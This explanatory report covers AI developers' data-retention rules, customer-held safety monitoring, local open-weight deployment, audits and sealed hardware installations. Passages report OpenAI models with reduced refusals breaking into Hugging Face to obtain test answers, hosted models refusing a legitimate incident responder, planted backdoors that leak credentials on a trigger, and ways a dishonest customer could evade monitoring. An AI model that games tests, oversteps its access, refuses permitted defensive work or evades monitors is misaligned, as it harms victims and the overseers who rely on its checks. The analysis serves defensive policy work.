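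Some features store data even under ZDR, including uploaded files, saved conversations, fine-tuning and batch jobs. A tester who uploads a client's network diagram as a file leaves a copy with OpenAI until someone deletes it. OpenAI may also keep encrypted intermediate results from a prompt on its processors for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating the same computation. A customer approved for ZDR becomes responsible for its users' compliance with OpenAI's policies.

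Under ZDR, classifiers still examine each request as it arrives, but the developer has no stored history to search for patterns across requests.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

In June 2026, Anthropic decided that it needed this history for its strongest models. From 9 June, it retained all prompts and outputs for 30 days on its "Covered Models", then Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule overrode existing ZDR arrangements, so it affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their data.

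The rule also applied on other companies' clouds. A customer could keep ZDR for older Claude models, but had to separate that work from any work with Fable. On Microsoft's cloud, this meant creating another subscription. On Bedrock, some customers allowed Anthropic to receive their data, and three days later the government's export order made the models unavailable. InfoQ advised these customers to restore the old setting.

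Anthropic acknowledged in a report that its data retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow" (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). CX Today reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them.

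CX Today blamed this partly on a conflict between the rule and privacy law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That seems too strong as a general claim, because GDPR doesn't ban a company from storing personal data for 30 days, though the company needs a legal basis and suitable contracts with whoever stores it. Anthropic said the customers mostly understood the security argument but had trouble fitting another holder of sensitive data into their contracts and internal rules.

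On 19 August, OpenAI announced its alternative, Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across stored interactions without letting OpenAI's staff see the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI was already testing PSP with early customers and planned a wider rollout and a technical white paper in September.

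The next day, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, posted that Anthropic would also let customers keep the data in infrastructure they "own and control", according to the technology news site The Stack. He said the company had been working on this with more than 100 customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) adds that eight members of a financial-sector security group had spent months on the design with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore probably started this work before OpenAI's preview, though competition may have made it announce sooner.

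Anthropic announced the design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. It also offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready, which took almost 12 weeks. This offer is in tension with the argument for the June rule. Anthropic may have judged that large, well-known companies were unlikely to misuse Fable, but it had also justified retention by pointing to criminals who steal such companies' credentials. During those 12 weeks, it would have been less likely to notice someone using a bank's stolen credentials.

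The public beta of EFS began on Monday, 23 November. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reported that it was available directly from Anthropic and through AWS and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's cloud to follow.

### The terms in late November 2026

A partner now has several arrangements to choose from, if the developer considers it eligible.

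| Arrangement | Who can use it | Where the prompts and responses are | Which people may read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Covered Models | Any commercial customer, for the Fable models; approved partners, for Mythos | With Anthropic for at least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, by default | AWS customers | With AWS for up to 30 days | AWS reviewers, after a flag |
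| Temporary ZDR on the Fable models | Eligible customers, for their own internal business applications | Only in the customer's own records, if it keeps any | The customer's staff |
| EFS with every option on | Eligible organisations | In the customer's cloud account for 30 days | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's API default | Any API customer | With OpenAI for up to 30 days | OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI's ZDR | Approved customers | Only in the customer's own records, if it keeps any | The customer's staff |
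| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | Approved customers that set up their own storage | In storage that the customer controls | The customer's staff |

The temporary ZDR covers only Fable, not Mythos, and AWS says the arrangement will end on its service on 31 December 2026. A penetration-testing firm may not qualify, because Anthropic limits the arrangement to internal business applications, and testing a client's network isn't clearly one. Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also have to accept retention. OpenAI's Daybreak membership doesn't include ZDR either.

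The June rule still applies to customers outside Anthropic's enterprise plans, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. It doesn't cover Anthropic's Opus models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. A company that can accept a weaker model can therefore keep its old ZDR terms.

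### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose a bank uses Fable with every part of EFS switched on. An employee sends a prompt, the usual classifiers check it, and the model answers. The service then transfers the prompt and response to the bank's cloud account. Anthropic says that neither it nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. The bank encrypts the stored data with its own keys, decides which of its staff may open it, and records who does.

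Anthropic's monitoring software then reads the stored conversations. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's strongest models, told Metz that the cloud service runs this software in occasional 15-minute scans. The software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. The bank's keys therefore have to give the software access to the text, although the encryption keeps Anthropic's employees from reading it.

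If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The bank's security team can fetch the case from the bank's storage or have it sent to the system that collects the bank's other security alerts. Help Net Security reports that a case contains neither prompts nor responses, while Turow says the alert gives details about the related transcripts. These accounts can both be true if the case identifies which conversations the team should open in the bank's storage.

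According to Turow, Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the conversations behind it. This wasn't clear in September, when Anthropic said only that flags would go directly to the customer. A dishonest customer can still ignore warnings about itself, but because of the alert, Anthropic will know that there were some.

The arrangement differs by cloud. On Bedrock and Google's service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all data stays within its environment. Turow didn't say whether Anthropic's alert also covers these deployments, so a partner would need to ask both Anthropic and the cloud company who will be told about a flag.

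Customers can choose separately whether to store the logs in their own account, use their own encryption keys and have review fully automated. For example, a firm could store the logs itself and still let Anthropic's reviewers look at flagged content. None of the options changes the model's behaviour, price or rate limits. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing, reading and moving the data.

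For text, the storage bill should be small. A firm that exchanged a gigabyte of text with the model every day would be storing about 30 gigabytes at any time, which costs less than a dollar a month at typical cloud prices. Staff cost much more because, as Help Net Security points out, the customer now has to deal with the alerts. A large bank already employs people to handle alerts around the clock. A penetration-testing firm with a dozen employees probably doesn't, and its ordinary work will set off far more false alarms than the bank's.

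The companies that helped design EFS included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and a quarter of the Fortune 100. Their needs may not match a small firm's. Some of them praised EFS in Anthropic's announcement, before they could have used the finished product. Their praise shows that the design fits their rules, but it doesn't show that the design catches attackers.

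Anthropic also hasn't explained why it needs 30 days of data rather than 10 or 90. It says it analyses a "rolling window" of traffic, but not how long the window is. If the window were seven days, an attacker who waited eight days between steps would never have two steps in the same window. Keeping the length secret makes this harder to exploit, but it also means customers can't judge how long an attacker would have to wait between steps.

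### How Private Safety Processing works

PSP follows similar steps. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across stored prompts and responses. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. OpenAI gets only the category and severity of the suspected misuse, and uses them to decide whether to act against the account.

In the ZDR version, the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI said in August that it was also developing a version in which it would store the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. This would save a small firm the work of running the storage. A court could then order OpenAI to preserve the encrypted files, but they would be of little use to anyone without the customer's keys.

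Before EFS reached customers, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to disagree about who should hold the evidence. *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (CBINEWS, 2026) cites Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research as saying that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate cases, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. That description was fair in August, but with EFS, Anthropic now has an arrangement much like OpenAI's for eligible customers and keeps its original rule for everyone else.

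A short alert reveals very little. If OpenAI used ten categories and four levels of severity, there would be only 40 possible alerts, so each would carry at most about 5.3 bits of information about the conversation, less than the 8 bits normally used to store one letter. A client's source code couldn't leak through a few alerts, even if the monitoring software were faulty. But this holds only if the software sends nothing else, which customers can't confirm from the alerts alone.

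When OpenAI previewed PSP, the technical details weren't public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported. OpenAI has since added PSP to its documentation, which directs customers to a white paper and a setup guide. A published design is easier to criticise than a promise, but customers also need evidence that the software OpenAI runs matches the design. An independent audit could provide this, as could remote attestation, in which hardware signs a report of the code it is running.

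In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads its work on private infrastructure, argues that such techniques can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. He also says they create problems with appeals, incidents and software updates. For example, OpenAI has to change its monitoring software as attackers change their methods, and each change could invalidate what an auditor had checked. According to Metz, OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts from the company even while the model processes them.

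### When the developer can still keep or read content

Providers may keep some images whatever retention setting the customer chooses. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. If a classifier flags an image as possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for human review, even under zero data retention (ZDR). AWS may also store and review such images on Bedrock.

OpenAI reserves the right to make a particular model ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring, even for customers it has approved for these controls. It can also move those customers to an arrangement called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing. OpenAI then keeps encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, but people don't review them unless the law requires it. For at least some services, these logs may contain flagged content and a sample of other requests.

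The other right, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and have people read it, if OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. The right applies only to named customers and models, and other content stays under the existing terms.

OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing before using either right. The notice gives an honest firm a chance to stop sending sensitive material or warn its clients, but it also gives a dishonest one a chance to stop the misuse or move to another provider. OpenAI still can't read earlier conversations that it never stored, so Safety Retention works best against a customer that continues the misuse after being notified.

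Anthropic can withdraw its temporary zero data retention (ZDR). Under its default arrangement, it can keep content for more than 30 days for a safety investigation or when the law requires it.

If the customer stores the logs, legal demands for them also go to the customer. A court that wanted a bank's prompts would have to approach the bank, which has its own lawyers and knows which material is privileged. This protects the bank from being drawn into a lawsuit against the developer. Courts could still obtain the logs, however, and a firm that had never kept its prompts would now have 30 days of them for an opponent to request.

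### Stolen keys, rogue employees and dishonest partners

How well these designs detect misuse depends on who is misusing the account. The table compares the designs with ordinary retention and with ZDR on its own.

| Who misuses the account | The developer holds the logs | ZDR alone | The customer holds the logs and both sides get alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider with a stolen key | The developer can see unusual requests but may not know what is normal for the customer | Only checks on single requests | The customer can compare the alert with its own work and cancel the key |
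| A rogue employee | The developer can investigate but may not know the employee's duties | Only checks on single requests | Works if the employee can't control the alerts or the logs |
| The partner organisation itself | The developer can read the evidence without the partner's help | Only checks on single requests | The developer knows the type of misuse but needs the partner's help to see the evidence |

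Customer-held logs work well against an outsider with a stolen key, because the customer has a strong reason to help. A security manager at the customer who receives an alert about exploits at 3 am can find out within minutes whether any staff were working, while the model's developer would have to guess.

But the outsider may have stolen more than the key. The criminals that Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters took AI keys from companies they had already broken into. Somebody who controls a company's cloud account may be able to read the alerts, delete the logs or block the monitoring software. The company can make this harder by storing the logs in a separate account that doesn't allow early deletion. It also needs to read its alerts promptly, because one thief in Anthropic's reports attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. An alert left unread over a long weekend would have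 been too late.

How well alerts work against a rogue employee depends largely on the size of the organisation. In a large bank, the alert goes to a security team, and the trader or programmer it concerns never sees it. In a four-person testing firm, the rogue employee may also be the administrator who holds the keys and reads the alerts, so the firm could send its alerts to two people. The developer's own alert also helps, because the developer can contact the firm's owner if nobody responds.

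A dishonest partner is much harder to catch when it keeps the logs itself. If the owners of a testing firm were selling exploits to criminals, they would receive the alerts about their own misuse and could learn from them what the monitoring software detects. They could also refuse to share the logs or edit them first. The developer would have only its own alerts, the firm's application and whatever outsiders reported.

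Anthropic caught a platform that was serving life scientists in unsupported countries and hiding their requests behind a ZDR service. If that service had sent Anthropic alerts about patterns of biology requests, without their content, Anthropic might have noticed sooner. Against this adversary, EFS and PSP are better than ZDR alone but worse than ordinary retention.

It therefore makes sense for developers to offer these designs first to organisations they have already checked. A large bank is unlikely to use its whole security department to make weapons, and stolen keys and rogue employees are more realistic threats. A developer could require a new testing firm with no public record to accept ordinary retention for its first year, though the firm's clients might then go to an older competitor with better privacy terms.

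### Telling a false alarm from a true one

OpenAI has to decide whether to act on an alert without seeing what caused it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that the company had given few details on how PSP would handle false positives. According to CBINEWS, Gogia called the architecture entirely workable and said the difficulty was validating the alerts.

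The imaginary provider with 100,000 accounts had 1,000 penetration testers among its customers, and its three-flag rule picked out 19 misused accounts and 621 innocent ones. Reviewers could clear most of the testers only by comparing their targets with their declared scope. A provider with only a category and a severity wouldn't know the target, so it couldn't improve on having about 3% of its alerts correct.

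The severity rating helps somewhat. Suppose the software rates 80% of the misused accounts and 20% of the innocent ones as severe. The severe alerts would then cover about 15 misused accounts and 124 innocent ones, so about 11% of these alerts would be correct. Suspending all of these accounts would still cut off about eight honest customers for every misuser, and would let four misusers continue.

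The monitoring software could send OpenAI fewer false alarms if it knew the declared scope. The testing firm could store a list of its clients' internet addresses alongside the logs, and the software could check each target against the list before raising an alert. OpenAI would not learn who the clients were. But the firm would write the list itself, so a dishonest firm could add its victims' addresses.

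Otherwise, OpenAI has to ask the customer, who will say the work was an authorised test whether or not that is true. OpenAI lets customers support an appeal by sharing the relevant content, but a customer that controls its own logs could leave out or rewrite the worst parts. The developer could guard against this by keeping a cryptographic hash of each exchange, a short code computed from the text. Changing even one character gives a different code, so the developer could check that a transcript had not been altered without having stored it. It could also ask for every exchange in a given hour and notice if any were missing.

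The penetration-testing firm would then have to show OpenAI its client's network to prove the test was legitimate. Its contract may forbid this without the client's permission. If OpenAI suspends the account in the meantime, the firm may have to stop the test until the client replies.

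## Why partners run models on their own machines, and what they take on

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that offers AI models and datasets for download, had to investigate a break-in, and the hosted models it tried first refused to help. The intruder got in through a malicious dataset that ran code during processing. Over a weekend, it collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents ran the whole attack, taking tens of thousands of actions.

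The security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI models to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. To do this, the team had to send large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code to commercial APIs, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face concluded that the safeguards couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. It didn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reported that they were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

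The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face doesn't mention altering the model, so GLM-5.2's refusal training was apparently no obstacle. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. This shows the benefit of using AI at all, but not how much time was lost to the refusals. In *The safety penalty*, a commentary for the security vendor Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) says the switch delayed the response but doesn't say by how long.

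Another benefit Hugging Face saw in running the model itself was that no attacker data, including the credentials in it, left its environment. That can be true only of the second attempt, because the providers had already received the requests they blocked. Hugging Face doesn't say whether those requests contained credentials. Under Anthropic's retention rule at the time, anything the team sent to Fable would normally have stayed with Anthropic for 30 days.

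On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to test their hacking ability, and they broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. The attacking models therefore worked under fewer restrictions than the models the defenders first tried.

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that a company in the middle of an incident can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or its account get flagged. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, notes that Delangue's business depends on open models and that he has opposed restrictions on them. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure. It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but added that this was no argument against safety measures on hosted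 models.

### Whether vetted access would have been enough

OpenAI and Anthropic both had trusted-access programmes by July. Helton (2026) reports in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program with Opus 4.7 in April. Helton ran into the new safeguards that month when he asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of Git, a tool for tracking changes to code.

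Approval might have got Hugging Face's requests through, but the company would have needed it before the attack. OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its programme by 21 July, five days after Hugging Face published its disclosure. Other victims can't count on such quick approval, since OpenAI was already helping Hugging Face investigate an attack by OpenAI's own models. OpenAI doesn't say whether its models will now do the log analysis, and membership of its programme doesn't affect Claude's refusals. Since October, the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme has covered responding to break-ins, so a company that joins in advance should now have a hosted option for this kind of work.

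OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* says the refusals occurred because the provider couldn't verify that the logs came from Hugging Face's systems or that an authorised security team was analysing them. With proof of both, the provider could have made a narrow exception to its safeguards. OpenMined, a non-profit, is developing technology to provide such proof, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. Proof of a log's origin would not rule out misuse, because a criminal could run an exploit on his own server, submit the genuine log and ask the model why the attack had failed. The provider would still need to know who the customer was and what else they had asked for.

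The case started a wider argument about safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, said developers should rethink who gets which abilities instead of removing the safeguards. Hugging Face's experience fits Kothari's view at least as well as Sacks's. It shows that safeguards designed for the general public can fail an honest defender, but removing them for everyone would also help people who falsely claim to be defenders.

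### Which reasons require a local copy

Better vetting would have resolved the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have wanted to keep stolen credentials inside its own network. Partners often have several reasons for running a model locally, and a hosted service can address some of them.

| Reason | What a hosted service can offer | When the partner needs a local copy |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses legitimate work | Approval through a trusted-access programme | The developer won't approve the work, or not in time |
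| The data is sensitive | Storage in a chosen region, or logs that only the customer can open | The data may not leave the site even for processing |
| The work is classified | A service on machines inside the classified network | Nobody offers such a service on that network |
| The network has no outside connection | Nothing, unless the host is on the same network | Almost always |
| The partner uses the model heavily all day | A lower price | Owning the hardware costs less |
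| Results must be repeatable | A promise to keep one version running | The work must stay repeatable after the promise ends |
| Researchers need to study or alter the model's internals | Fine-tuning, and whatever measurements the host provides | The research needs the weights themselves |

Whether a hospital needs to run a model locally can depend on the exact wording of its data rules. If the rules require records to stay in the country, a regional service that stores and processes them there may be enough. If the concern is who can read the logs, the hospital could use a service like Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can store them in the customer's own cloud account. But in both cases the model still processes each prompt on the provider's or cloud company's hardware, so neither arrangement satisfies a rule that records may not leave the building.

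Local deployment is cheaper only at high volumes. At the early-2025 prices that Solaiman and colleagues gave for Llama 3.1 405B, the $200,000 that a partner would spend on processors could instead buy 40 billion tokens of hosted input. To use that many in three years, the partner would have to process about 37 million a day, and running the model locally would also require paying for servers, electricity and staff. If each of Hugging Face's 17,000 events took up 500 tokens and the agents read the whole log ten times, they would process 85 million tokens, which would cost $425 at the hosted price. Cost alone wouldn't have justified buying hardware for one investigation, but it might for a firm that scans several million lines of code every night.

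Scientists have a stronger case for running models locally. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open weights let independent researchers replicate work and check developers' claims, and that some research on how models work needs direct access to their parameters. For example, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. In a separate test, they confined a backdoor to the built-in memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They couldn't have done this by sending prompts to a hosted model. Another team that wants to check the result needs exactly the same weights, even if newer versions have come out since.

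Most of the other reasons for running a model locally don't require the partner to be able to read its weights. A bank that needs a model inside its own building could use a sealed copy of a closed model, as long as it accepts the refusals the developer trained into it. Hugging Face would probably have gained little from a sealed copy that refused the same requests.

### Closed models on customers' premises

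OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) set out two safety terms for the labs' nuclear security work: "careful and selective review of use cases" and consultations with OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances.

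In May 2025, a company representative and armed guards brought the weights of OpenAI's o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to a press report that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong. The report appears to be Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), published by Vox. If OpenAI delivers new versions the same way, every update requires another trip.

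By August 2025, researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia were sharing the installation. Los Alamos's plans for Venado included studying how plutonium ages and working on guardrails against biological threats. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos said in its announcement who reads the logs, who updates the model or whether OpenAI can stop the model. A review of use cases lets OpenAI object to a project before it starts. To find out whether a scientist later used the model for something else, OpenAI would need to see the logs on the classified network or rely on the laboratories' supervision.

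Google sells on-site Gemini as a product that many customers can order. Google has to rely on a customer's administrators for any information about how that customer uses the sealed version. The hardware shielding guards against copying but doesn't let Google see what users ask.

The US military and its suppliers disagreed in 2026 about how much control a developer should keep. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic refused to give the Department of War full access to Claude and objected to contract terms that would have allowed uses such as mass surveillance. In the court case that followed, the government's lawyer described Anthropic's ability to alter its software as a danger, although OpenAI had made the same kind of continuing access a condition of its own agreement with the department.

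On a network with no outside connection, a developer cannot see prompts, change a classifier or stop the model remotely. It can still influence the model through the next update, which the customer's staff have to install. The staff can test the update first, but tests may miss a change that takes effect only in rare situations. A customer that fears sabotage by the developer could refuse all updates, but it would then keep an ageing model and any flaws attackers had since discovered.

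### What the partner has to do itself

A partner that chooses an open-weight model first needs hardware and people who can run it. Forkast reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H100 processor holds 80, so the weights alone would require ten processors, which would have cost about $250,000 in early 2025. One commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure claimed that four "sparks", presumably NVIDIA's small desktop machines, were enough for this kind of investigation. That may be possible if the weights are stored at lower precision, but the commenter gave no results.

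Bianco thinks most security teams can't build and run such models in-house, and that Hugging Face could switch quickly only because hosting open models is its business. He advises teams to track how often their hosted models refuse requests and to use the figures to plan a fallback. A penetration-testing firm that gets one refusal a month may decide a local model isn't worth the trouble.

A firm that runs a model on its own machines takes over work that a hosted provider would otherwise do. In joint guidance published in October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA sort the risks of open-weight models into five categories and 30 more specific types, and advise organisations to check where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A cryptographic signature lets the firm confirm that the file it downloaded is the one the developer published. If a model is unsigned, somebody may have repackaged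 it with a backdoor or without its safeguards.

The security company ProjectDiscovery showed how easily this can happen. Using a public dataset and a rented processor, its researchers hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When they ran the model through OpenAI's coding tool, it leaked a project's credentials as soon as the trigger appeared, Help Net Security reported. A team analysing a break-in is at particular risk because the attacker wrote some of the text in the log and could have put a trigger there. The team can limit the damage by running the model on machines that can't send data out. A signature doesn't protect against a developer that planted the backdoor itself, so it wouldn't ease the fear that the government's lawyer described.

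The model file may also be dangerous to open. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run hidden code when someone loads the file. The intruder who breached Hugging Face got in through a dataset in much the same way.

Filtering becomes the firm's job too. Retrained weights may lag behind new threats, so Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend controls that an organisation can update quickly, such as input filters, output checks, limits on access and request rates, and human oversight. Unlike a hosted provider, the firm holds its clients' contracts, so its software could block the model from attacking any address that isn't on a list of authorised targets. The firm needs this check because agents can stray outside the agreed scope, and nobody at a provider would be watching to pause a local model.

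Fine-tuning adds more work. Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless training data weakened a model's safeguards. If the firm trains its copy on old reports to improve the writing, it should test again whether the model stays within the limits of an assignment. When the developer fixes a flaw in the original model, the firm has to decide whether to install the new version, then repeat its own training and tests. Tse and colleagues warn that nobody can guarantee that users will adopt such fixes. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2. They acknowledge this weakness even though Z.ai has a commercial interest in open models.

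The firm also has to lock the server room, make sure the faulty disks it replaces don't leave with the weights still on them, and watch for newly reported flaws in the software that runs the model. Attackers read the same reports, so if the firm puts off patching until a quiet week, it may be too late. A theft would expose the clients' data and, if the model is restricted, its weights. GLM-5.2's weights are already public.

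Supervising staff may be the hardest duty for a small firm. Under hosted access, the developer might notice an employee who uses the model to attack a former employer. With a local model, only colleagues can notice, and in a small firm the same person may run the server and review its logs.

### What contracts and audits can recover

A developer that installs a closed model at a partner's site can write these duties into the contract. It can require certain filters, copies of the logs, inspections and reports of break-ins. Z.ai has no comparable control over Hugging Face, because it released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model with almost no conditions. The partner's clients or insurers may impose their own duties for an open-weight model, but only if they know the partner is using one.

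A good local log can hold more than a hosted one. Besides the prompts, responses and tool calls, the firm can record which tester typed each prompt and for which client. But the firm also controls the evidence if it comes under suspicion. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the company hadn't released the logs of its models' break-ins at outside organisations. Only Anthropic could provide those logs. A dishonest firm could also edit its logs before handing them over.

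Hashes, short codes computed from a text, can reveal such editing. The logging software adds to each entry the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The firm could hide this by recalculating every later hash, so it has to give the latest one to the developer or an auditor, perhaps every evening. A typical hash is 64 characters long and doesn't reveal what the log contains, so even a sealed site could send it out on paper. The next audit would expose any later change to the entries logged before the hash was sent.

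This protects only what the firm recorded. The firm could leave out a session, or run a second copy of the model with logging switched off. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the log with records that the firm doesn't control. A client's firewall, for example, records the traffic that reaches its network, so an attack that appears there but not in the log needs an explanation. This comparison doesn't work for attacks on victims who aren't clients, because the auditor doesn't know whom to ask for records.

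An audit's chance of catching misuse also depends on how many sessions the auditor reads. Suppose the firm runs 10,000 sessions a year, 20 of which are misuse, and an auditor who always recognises misuse reads 300 sessions chosen at random. Each of the 20 has a 97% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. Reading 1,000 sessions raises it to 88%. The auditor could do better by running a classifier over the whole log and reading the flagged sessions first. But if misuse is spread evenly over the year, an annual audit would find it about six months late on average, while a hosted provider could block the account the same day.

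The one advantage of the delay is that the firm's clients should have fixed most of the flaws in the logs by the time of an annual audit. The firm wanted a local model partly to keep unpatched flaws from outsiders, and an auditor is an outsider. The auditor can also read the logs at the firm's office without taking a copy.

The auditor may also have to examine the model, since the firm can alter any model whose weights it can read, open or closed. If the file's hash matches the original, its weights are unchanged, but the firm could be running a different file. If the firm has fine-tuned the model, the hash won't match and the auditor has to test the altered version. Tse and colleagues say that proper audits of open-weight systems require full access to the weights and the model's internal states. Auditing a restricted model this way would give one more person access to weights that the developer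 is trying to share with few people.

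## Technical controls on a model that runs on a partner's machines

An auditor has to check the penetration-testing firm's local model because the firm can read and change the weights. The developer could instead install a sealed copy, which the firm can use but can't read, copy or alter. The firm's prompts would stay in its own building, and the developer's classifiers and logging software would be installed with the model. But the seal depends on hardware at the firm's site, where the developer has no staff.

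That hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the industry calls the use of TEEs confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes three properties of a TEE. The first is confidentiality, which means that the processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the machine's operating system never has. The second is integrity, which means that the hardware detects tampering with that memory. The third is attestation, which means that the hardware signs a measurement of the software it loaded, so that a distant party can check the software before trusting it. For large models, the protected area covers a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the calculation. The links between them are also encrypted.

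### A sealed installation, step by step

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how a developer can put a closed model on machines that someone else runs. With classifiers and a log added, the procedure for the testing firm would look like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the firm. The firm can copy the file, but it's useless without the key, which the developer keeps.
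2. The firm switches on its server. The hardware starts a TEE and loads the developer's software, which includes the program that runs the model, the classifiers and the logging code.
3. The hardware computes a hash of that software and signs it in an attestation report. NVIDIA's chips sign with a private key fused in during manufacturing, which no software can read.
4. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If the firm had removed a classifier, the hash would be different and the server would refuse to release the key.
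5. The key server sends the key into the TEE's protected memory, where the software decrypts the weights.
6. The firm sends a prompt. The classifiers check the prompt and the model's answer, and the logging code records both.

An attestation report shows that a genuine TEE exists, but the machine asking for the key may not be the one the report describes. *OpenPcc* (2026), a prototype for running models on rented servers, solves this by having the TEE create a fresh pair of encryption keys whenever it starts. The public key goes into the signed report, and the private key never leaves the TEE. The reply is encrypted with that public key, so if the firm forwarded another machine's report, it couldn't decrypt the reply.

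The weights are separate from the software, so they need their own check. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the attested software computes a hash of the weights and adds it to the attestation report. An auditor's program, also running in a TEE, can test secret weights and link the score to their hash. The firm would then know that it was running the version the auditor tested, without seeing the weights. This could partly reassure a customer that fears secret changes by the developer.

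The key server also gives the developer some control over updates, because the developer can refuse to renew the key for any version except the latest. If the firm had to renew every 30 days, it could postpone an urgent fix for at most 30 days.

### Whose secrets the hardware protects

Most services built on TEEs protect users from the company that runs the servers. One example is Google's Private AI Compute, described in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). Meta designed its Private Processing service so that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can read the messages its AI summarises. Sun and Guzzo present a similar open-source system from TikTok in *Private AI* (2026). OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also aim to keep prompts from the developer's staff. A sealed local copy of a model uses the same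 hardware to protect the developer's secrets from the user, who now runs the machine.

| | A service that hides prompts | A sealed local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machine | The developer or a cloud company | The partner |
| What the TEE hides from them | The user's prompts | The developer's weights |
| Who checks the attestation report | The user's device | The developer's key server |
| What an attacker gets by breaking the TEE | Prompts that pass through that machine | A copy of the weights that works indefinitely |

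Meta's design lets only limited technical records, such as error logs, leave the protected area, because a detailed log could leak messages. The developer of a dual-use model, by contrast, wants a detailed log, which the testing firm can accept more easily if the log stays in the firm's building.

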